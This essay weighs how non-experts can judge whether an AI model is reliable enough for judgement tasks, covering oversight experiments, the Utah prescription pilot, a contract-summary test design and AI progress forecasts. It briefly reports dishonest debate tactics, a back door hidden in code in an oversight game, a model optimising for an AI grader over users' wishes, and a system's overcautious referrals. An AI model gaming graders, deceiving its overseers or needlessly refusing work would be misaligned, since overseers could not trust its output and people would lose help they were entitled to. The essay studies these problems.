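John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks a client's lack of expertise is a basic obstacle to outsourcing intellectual work. His essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in transparent ink. The clients don't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth argues that such clients also can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, or notice when the work has gone wrong, so they can't rely on trial and error to fix it.

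In the comments, Jonathan Paulson replied that this "proves way too much". He argued that most office work is done for people who couldn't do it themselves, and that it succeeds because being confident that work is right is often easier than doing it. Apple makes iPhones, for example, even though Tim Cook could not have designed one. Wentworth answered that in most of the successful cases, the client could have done each part of the work, only wanted to impress other non-experts, or bought a standard product. Patients are easy to fool with placebos, for example, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work.

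Wentworth's uncle runs a septic business and hired someone to write an app to track customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that the uncle didn't need to be a programmer to notice this. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle would have needed to be a programmer to pick a competent developer, and that he couldn't afford to keep trying.

Someone who can recognise a failure but couldn't have prevented it can often still get a good result from a model, because repeated attempts cost little. For example, a person who wants an app could ask a model for ten versions for less than one developer would charge, and keep the one that works best.

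Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives cases where this works well. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but little time to check, and anyone can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working, though a team of engineers took years to write its code. Models can also make checking easier. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that if a model points to a possible bug, a programmer can confirm it much more easily than find it. But this kind of help still requires someone who can judge what the model points out. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had an AI reviewer, and they treated its serious and trivial complaints much alike.

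"Easier than doing it" doesn't mean easy, and the two sides often have different parts of the same task in mind:

| Task | What a non-expert can see | What takes more than that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku | Whether the solution is right | Nothing |
| Booking website | Whether a booking goes through | Whether strangers can read customers' card details |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Whether the patient recovers | Whether the patient would have recovered anyway |
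| Advice on an insurer's offer | Whether it answers the question | Whether a court would agree |

Paulson's reply holds for the middle column, and Wentworth's argument holds for much of the last column. A website can look finished and pass every check its owner knows how to make, and still have a serious security flaw. The attractive but fake picture of the bathroom on the Remote Labor Index was similar. A model's advice to a family with a fire claim falls mostly in the last column, and the family may only find out whether it was right by going to court.

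Research has the same division. In a talk on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. Purely conceptual work is harder to check, because an argument about how a future system might behave can be persuasive but wrong, with no result to show the error. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he suggests that some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than work in other sciences.

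Non-experts can also become able to judge results that they couldn't judge before. One commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that Louis XV of France could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody in his time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. When companies developed COVID-19 vaccines, health authorities could test them with a well-established kind of trial. Inventing a vaccine still took rare expertise, but officials who couldn't have designed one could read the trial's result. The foundation officer will have such a trial only after the foundation has paid for the vaccine.

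## How a non-expert can find out whether a model is good enough

People had to decide which experts to trust long before language models existed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies a modern version of this problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. The novice doesn't trust her own opinions on the subject and has no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might still have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

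### What each kind of evidence is worth for a model

A novice can't check most of the claims in an expert's argument. She can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman also counts quick, smooth replies as evidence, but much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Such replies are almost no evidence that a model is right, since its wrong answers are usually as quick and smooth as its right ones.

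A vendor's demonstration is also weak evidence that a model is good enough. A model that gets 20% of cases wrong will still get through five random cases without a mistake about a third of the time. The presenter may also have tried cases beforehand and chosen ones the model gets right.

Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they all copied the same source. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand of them add no evidence that he is right. Several models may give the same wrong answer because they learned from much the same text. Adoption by other organisations has a similar weakness. If a hundred publishers use a model to read contracts, their choice is useful evidence only if some of them tested it. Even the publishers that tested it may have had less to lose from its mistakes, or no lawyer to compare it with.

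Credentials are weaker evidence of ability for a model than for a person, because a model with one skill is less likely to have the others that usually go with it in people. It can pass a law exam without having learned to ask a client questions or to recognise a case it can't handle. A high benchmark rank is also weak evidence, because it only shows how a model compares with other models. The best model on a legal benchmark might be wrong 2% of the time or 20%, and the highest error rate a user can accept could be anywhere in between.

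A vendor's interest in the result is a reason to check its figures closely. Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, told the state that the system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. The claim appears in the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study behind it. In the same cases, the system and the clinicians chose the same leading diagnosis 81% of the time. The cases came from urgent care, so neither percentage gives an error rate for renewing prescriptions.

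A non-expert can test whether a model's answers are biased towards the person asking by posing the same question from both sides of a dispute. If she asks as an author and is told that a disputed clause favours the author, then asks as the publisher and is told that it favours the publisher, at least one answer is wrong.

According to Goldman, an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has for judging that expert. A novice can't follow the calculations behind an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. Few human experts have a record that a client can inspect. Hardly any lawyer could show how accurate her last 200 contract summaries were. But a model can summarise 200 old contracts in an afternoon, and someone who can't judge the summaries herself can get a track record for the model if she can afford to pay a lawyer to mark them.

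*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices can reach a better justified judgement when experts disagree. Novices have more to go on when judging a model, because they can give it a test of 200 questions. The pessimism may well be right about two professors arguing on television, since a viewer can't test them that way.

### Experiments on people who know less than the system

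In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment now called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Ordinary people then try to get good answers out of the model without expert help. Experts score the answers only at the end, which shows whether the method of supervising the model worked.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions from specialist subjects and questions about stories they had too little time to read. They could chat with a model that was often wrong. They did clearly better with its help than without it, and also better than the model alone.

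Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study lost accuracy by overruling the model, perhaps because they read a fixed answer, while Bowman's participants could question the model. But conversation isn't enough by itself, since the volunteers in the Oxford medical trial also chatted with a model and gained nothing. They had to work out which symptoms to mention, whereas Bowman's participants had the whole question in front of them.

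A non-expert can use debate, in which two models argue for different answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't see. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker models acting as judges chose correctly 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without.

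Those models are now old, and the judges in the experiment lacked only the text and could understand a quotation once they saw it. An editor reading a contract has the text but doesn't know what it means in law. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks in 2024, with models as judges. Judges who lacked the text did better with debate than when they answered directly, but the results were mixed when judges had the same information as the debaters. A debater can also win dishonestly with an argument so long that the judge never finds the false step, a problem Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020.

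Later work suggests that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated the models' skill on the Elo scale used in chess. They estimated that overseeing a system 400 points stronger would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding a back door hidden in code. These percentages come from models playing artificial games, so they don't carry over to a person checking a contract.

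A non-expert can still reach better answers by questioning a model or hearing the opposing argument, but neither method shows her how often she is wrong. In each of these experiments, the researchers needed an answer key to measure that.

### A second model as the checker

Asking a second model to check the first one's work is cheap and often worthwhile. The second model can catch a wrong date, a missed page, a sum that doesn't add up or a quotation that isn't in the document. Doctronic's proposal to Utah includes a model that reviews every conversation with a patient.

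Both models may make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so switching to another company's model only partly solves the problem.

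Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. The table shows what their agreement is worth:

| | Errors are independent | Half of each model's errors are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models agree | 82% of cases | 90% of cases |
| Both are wrong | 1% of cases | 5% of cases |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The models agree more often when they share errors, so a user who is reassured by agreement will trust their answers more, even though the agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right.

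She can test the checker by planting mistakes. A lawyer could alter 40 correct summaries, for example by changing who pays if someone sues, and mix them with 40 unaltered ones. The share of altered summaries that the checker flags is an estimate of d in the cost rule, and the share of unaltered ones it flags is its false alarm rate. The estimate of d will probably be too high, because a model may notice a lawyer's invented mistakes more easily than the mistakes models make. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge had a related problem, as it was too lenient with newer agents.

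A second model marks answers much more dependably when it can compare them with an expert's. For example, it needs no legal knowledge to notice that a summary gives a notice period of 30 days where a lawyer's answer gives 90. Once a lawyer has written the answer key, a second model can therefore do much of the marking.

### Handing over in stages

The easiest way to start is to test the model on old cases with known outcomes, where its mistakes won't hurt anyone. But old cases may be tidier than new ones, and some tasks, such as choosing between grants, have no usable records.

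Next, the model can run on live cases alongside the people who do the work now, with nobody using its answers. This "shadow" stage exposes the model to real inputs, such as blurred scans and documents with missing pages. It also gives the fairest comparison, because people decide without seeing the model's answers.

After that, people can work from the model's answers but review every one before it takes effect. Their agreement with the model will usually rise, and some of the rise may be deference. If a lawyer agreed with the model on 85% of contracts in the shadow stage and agrees on 97% once she sees its answer first, someone else should review a few of those contracts independently. The organisation should move to reviewing a sample only when reviews of every case go well. People should draw that sample at random, because if the model selects the cases, it may leave out the ones where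 it is confidently wrong.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried a staged hand-over with real patients. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and then approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

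The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed to three phases:

| Phase | Who gets reviewed | When physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician. The plan has no shadow stage. It lists the rates Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no required level for these rates.

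The original list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients came to little more than one per drug. The state has since tightened the rule to require 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. By the 3/n rule, 250 prescriptions without a serious error would rule out a serious-error rate above about 1.2% for that group. Moving to the next phase also requires the office's approval.

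In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

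Multiplying these figures gives about 85% agreement between the system and the physicians across all requests. If the physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the overcautious referrals, a program that renewed everything would have matched their decisions on about 74%. The system does more than approve every request, but the 91% figure makes its advantage over such a program look larger than it is.

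Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, not the 91% that the first had approved, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it.

The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from information the system had collected. If the system never asked about a new symptom, the physicians might not have known that anything was missing. The state has begun an independent review, which could address this by having other physicians question some of the patients directly.

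About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. But a physician had approved every prescription, so the result is weak evidence of how safe the system would be on its own. Outside testers who tried to break the system found potential weaknesses. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

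The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The two have since set up a joint working group.

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the phase where physicians review everything. That caution seems right, but it means Utah had not yet tested the system without full review. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state had to make a new decision to extend it.

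The wider programme grew in the meantime. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that new pilots would cover acne and physical therapy after childbirth as well as prescriptions. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

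The acne pilot has the pass marks that Doctronic's plan lacks. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only after hundreds of cases in which physicians and the system have agreed at least 95% of the time and the system has missed no "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient. These rules are better, but an agreement mark also needs a rule for cases where physicians disagree with each other. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% mark if only the first physician's opinion counted, but pass if either physician's approval were enough.

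### An editor who wants contracts summarised

Suppose an editor with no legal training at a small publishing house signs 200 contracts a year with authors, illustrators and translators. A lawyer charges $152 to summarise each contract and makes a serious error in 2% of the summaries, while a model would cost $2 per contract. The average serious error costs the house $3,000. These numbers are invented, but the editor could estimate her own.

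She and the lawyer first agree that a serious error is any mistake that would have changed whether she signed or what she asked to change. They also list 12 questions that every summary must answer, such as when the rights return to the author, whether the contract renews automatically, and who pays if someone sues. She can check the fee against the contract herself, but she can't tell whether the summary is right about who pays for a lawsuit.

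**The pass mark.** By the cost rule, the threshold is 2% + 150/3,000, or 7%. If she has no idea how often the lawyer is wrong, she can assume never, which gives a stricter threshold of 5%. To be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 7%, she needs:

| Serious errors in the test | Contracts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 42 |
| 1 | 66 |
| 2 | 88 |

She should choose one row before the test starts. If she begins with 42 contracts, finds an error and keeps adding contracts until the total looks good enough, a bad model gets several chances to pass. The smallest test also fails many good models. A model with a true error rate of 1% has a 66% chance of making no errors in 42 contracts and an 86% chance of making at most one in 66, so she chooses the test with 66 contracts.

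The lawyer draws 66 contracts at random from the past year's files and answers the 12 questions for each before seeing anything the model wrote. The editor doesn't see the lawyer's answers. She uses ten other contracts to work out her instructions to the model, then keeps the instructions and the model version unchanged. She also makes sure the provider won't train on the contracts, and removes names where she can.

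A random sample may contain none of the rare clauses that do the most damage. The lawyer therefore prepares another 20 contracts with such clauses, for example an unlimited promise to cover the other side's legal costs, or an automatic renewal hidden in the definitions. The editor scores these separately, because including them would make the model's ordinary error rate look too high. The model has to flag all 20, but even that only rules out a miss rate above about 14%, so any contract worth more than $10,000 still goes to the lawyer.

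When a summary differs from the answer key, the lawyer rechecks the contract, because the key could be wrong. Writing the key and marking the summary costs $180 per contract, or about $15,500 for the whole test.

If the model passes, it spends two months in the shadow stage, while the lawyer still summarises every contract and the editor uses only the lawyer's summaries. This may reveal problems that the old files didn't have, such as a contract that someone changed by email after sending it. For the next 50 contracts, the editor reads the model's summary, and the lawyer checks it before she signs. After that, the lawyer checks one contract in four at random.

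In this last stage, the lawyer's checks cost $38 per contract on average. With a 1% error rate, the total expected cost is $70 per contract, compared with $212 for the lawyer alone. The saving of $142 pays for the test after about 109 contracts, or six to seven months. A publisher that signs 20 contracts a year would need more than five years to recover the cost of the test, and the model will have changed many times by then. Such a publisher would do better to share a test with other small publishers or to keep using the lawyer.

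**When to stop.** The editor writes down the rule in advance, before she has any savings she might want to protect. The lawyer goes back to checking everything if the model misses one of the dangerous clauses, or if there are two serious errors among the latest 30 contracts the lawyer has checked. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would meet the second condition in about 4% of such batches, and a model whose error rate had risen to 10% would meet it in about 82%.

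However, the editor checks only one contract in four and needs more than seven months to reach 30, so the alarm is too slow to rely on for catching a bad update.

**When to test again.** She should repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model, she changes her instructions, or the house starts signing a new kind of contract, such as one for film rights. TechTarget reports a similar worry about Utah from Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, who warns that vendors may make significant changes to a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder has already talked of adjusting the system to approve more renewals, and physicians' earlier reviews would not show how safe the adjusted system was.

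Repeating the contract test is much cheaper than running it the first time, because the lawyer has already written the answers. Marking 86 new summaries at $28 each costs about $2,400, and less if a second model first compares them with the lawyer's answers. When the editor improves her instructions because of a mistake the test revealed, she can use that contract only for practice and has to replace it in the test. The lawyer's random checks supply new contracts, as long as he answers the 12 questions before he reads the model's summary.

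If a new version fails, the editor can keep using the old one as long as the provider offers it. After that, she goes back to paying $152 a contract until another version passes.

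## Does rapid progress make eventual capability likely?

If a model fails the editor's contract test, she might still expect a later one to pass. Models have improved so quickly that a failure today can seem a poor guide to the next few years. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. Spelled out, the argument is:

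1. Models' measured ability has risen fast on many kinds of task.
2. Whatever caused the rise will continue.
3. Judgement tasks don't differ from the tasks models have mastered in any way that would stop it.
4. Models will therefore become good enough at judgement tasks in time, whatever they fail at today.

The conclusion also needs an assumption that people rarely state, that ability won't level off before it reaches the threshold.

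### "Eventually" and "soon"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told graduates at the University of Toronto in 2025 that AI will one day do everything people can do. He reasoned that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital one should be able to do the same things. This argument doesn't depend on any trend and gives no date. It also applies to machines in general, not to language models in particular. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually but thinks language models are the wrong way to get there.

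Other people expect that capability soon, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. These claims are about much more than the ability to summarise contracts. According to Mother Jones, most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

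Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bets in *Import AI 464* that AI systems are gaining useful abilities faster than people are finding new things they can do better than AI.

The two kinds of claim need different evidence. If progress became ten times slower tomorrow, Sutskever could still be right, but Kokotajlo would be wrong.

### How fast models have improved

People often share METR's graph of time horizons to suggest that models may soon replace many knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes. The graph measures software and similar tasks, and its slope depends on the years and tasks that go into it. These are METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon as of January 2026, with the yearly growth they imply:

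| Period | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Larger | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Larger | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth seems to have sped up around 2024 on both sets of tasks, but some of the difference between the sets comes from the tasks themselves. Switching to the larger set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models, which makes progress across the same models look faster. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the human times for the other 26.

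The trend continued in METR's November 2026 update. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and says models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Ability doesn't necessarily grow tenfold a year. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where each one represents the same increase. A task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. This is a good reason to distrust phrases like "ten times as capable", but newer models clearly complete tasks that older ones couldn't.

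Scores on difficult benchmarks have also risen quickly. In the table, the FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the OSWorld scores from Clark, and the everyday task scores from HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. The first ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, and the second from Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

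| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | About 30%, July 2025 | About 75%, June 2026 |
| OpenAI's everyday tasks (shopping, meal planning) | 49.3%, December 2025 | 80%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | Below 1%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |

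The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the early models had correctly solved all of those, the errors would explain less than half of the rise. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that other developers can't use. The 62.7% is from the neutral version, so it is the fairer number to compare.

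When a benchmark becomes too easy for models, researchers usually write a harder one. The median task took a person 2 minutes in OSWorld and takes about 1.6 hours in its successor, OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Clark expects scores to rise as they did on the first version, and past results support that. But the low starting score also shows that 75% on the old test meant much less than it seemed to, because a model can complete every task on a benchmark without being good at the kind of work the benchmark's name suggests.

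### Predictions that proved too sceptical

In January 2023, just after giving ChatGPT a D on a labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that by 30 January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms.

Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year and a B three years later. He first suspected that his blog post had entered the training data, but knowledgeable friends told him it hadn't. He then reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, also an A, on an exam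 from autumn 2023.

When Caplan announced the bet, a reader pointed out the flaw in his reasoning. Someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters. Still, GPT-4 could earn an A and make bad mistakes. On the first exam, it got 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics that needed only basic supply and demand.

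Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had put on results that AI systems later achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
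| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, the prediction market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* still put the chance of gold at 38%.

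These forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually captured. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended current trends. This result gives some support to extrapolation, though the program did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

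Winning a Math Olympiad gold medal isn't the same as being able to do research, as mathematicians pointed out at the time. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge as a student but was "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there. But they made this point only fourteen months before models saturated the FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark.

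### Predictions that proved too confident

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Sixty years later, machines still couldn't do all the work people can. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

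Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000.

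Hinton told Lohr that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right, but reading images is only part of the work. In a study Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and the rest on things like talking to patients and other doctors. Most of the approved AI tools look for a single condition, such as stroke, so they can't replace a radiologist. Many also do worse at hospitals other than the ones that supplied their training images.

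In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that within three years image generators would get at least three of five complicated prompts right. He claimed victory that September, but this was too early, as professional data labellers judged that the images were still wrong. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the bet's official judge agreed in 2025 that he had won.

People remember these predictions because they failed so clearly, so we can't tell from this list whether sceptics or enthusiasts are wrong more often. But the sceptics tended to underestimate how soon AI would pass particular tests, while Simon and Hinton were overconfident about AI replacing whole occupations. Someone who expects models to pass a contract test in a few years therefore has better precedents than someone who expects them to replace lawyers by then.

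### Training where nobody can check the answer automatically

Developers have made models much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. If this method produced most of the recent gains, the third premise looks doubtful, because judgement tasks lack the automatic check the method needs. METR's November tests are consistent with this objection, since models did well on long checkable tasks but poorly on those that needed judgement.

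Developers' main response is to train models with rubrics. An expert lists what a good answer should contain, and a second model marks each attempt against the list. For a contract summary, one item might be "states who pays if someone sues". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, it scored up to about 30% higher than a model trained on a single overall mark for each answer.

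The HealthBench result shows that reinforcement learning can work without an automatic check. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the result doesn't show that patients would get better advice. OpenAI's everyday tasks have the same limitation, because users wrote the rubrics for scoring them.

A model can also learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but we would expect this behaviour if graders miss things that users care about.

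Rubrics work best where experts can say in advance what matters. In Turekian and colleagues' vaccination plan example, the hard part was realising that refrigeration mattered, and an expert who puts refrigeration on the rubric has already done that part for the model. A model trained on thousands of such rubrics might learn to ask about local conditions, but checking this would require testing it on cases where nobody has told it what to look for. The lack of an automatic check is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress on judgement tasks, but not to expect none.

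### Benchmarks and real jobs

METR says on its time horizons page that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that agents did worse on the messier ones. Naam tries to measure the difference with data from inside two AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

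Such a gap wouldn't refute the argument if it stayed the same size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, performance on real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would overcome a gap like this, but he argues that the gap is widening. At 80% success, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

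Agents have still improved at real work. OpenAI estimates that their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents get better, which would hide some of the improvement. These figures support the first premise but weaken the case for "soon", at least for anyone who takes dates directly from METR's graph.

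### Tasks that need the exact answer

In *Are better models better?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans objects that a better model doesn't help with some tasks. He asked ChatGPT how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong number, and was still wrong after Evans gave it the right document and told it where to look. He couldn't have known the answers were wrong without finding the number himself, so an answer that was "perhaps more likely to be right" was useless to him.

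Evans also gives part of the reply when he allows that models may become right 99.99% of the time, in which case it might not matter whether they understand anything. People copy numbers from the wrong column too, and the cost rule applies to their mistakes in the same way. An agent can also write a short program to read the table. The program won't misread a digit, but the agent still has to choose the right table and column.

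However, a model that is wrong 20% of the time would have to halve its error rate about 11 times to reach 99.99% accuracy. Even by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra got more than a third of AA-AnalystAgent's questions wrong at least once in five attempts. These questions resemble Evans's. In one, described by IBTimes UK, the model has to work out from spending reports what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Nearly two years after Evans's essay, his objection still holds for anyone who needs every number to be right and can't realistically check them.

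### Knowledge that never reaches the model

An experienced foundation officer may know that an applicant has fallen out with the laboratory that was supposed to run the trial. If nobody has written this down, even a perfect reader of the application won't find it. New employees lack such knowledge too, but they pick it up within months. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted by Vox, argues that people become valuable partly by making small improvements as they work, and he sees no easy way to give models this ability.

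An organisation can supply some of the information the model lacks. It can connect the model to its email and past decisions, keep notes from one case to the next, and let the model ask questions. This takes work and raises privacy problems, and people won't write down everything they know, especially about each other. A better model can make better use of the notes it gets, but it still won't have the information that nobody wrote down. Overcoming this objection therefore depends on the organisation as well as the model's developer.

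### Whether the inputs will last

Part of the rise in ability comes from higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a $1 billion training cost would reach $80 billion after five years and $6.3 trillion after ten, which no company could pay. Training text may also run short. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

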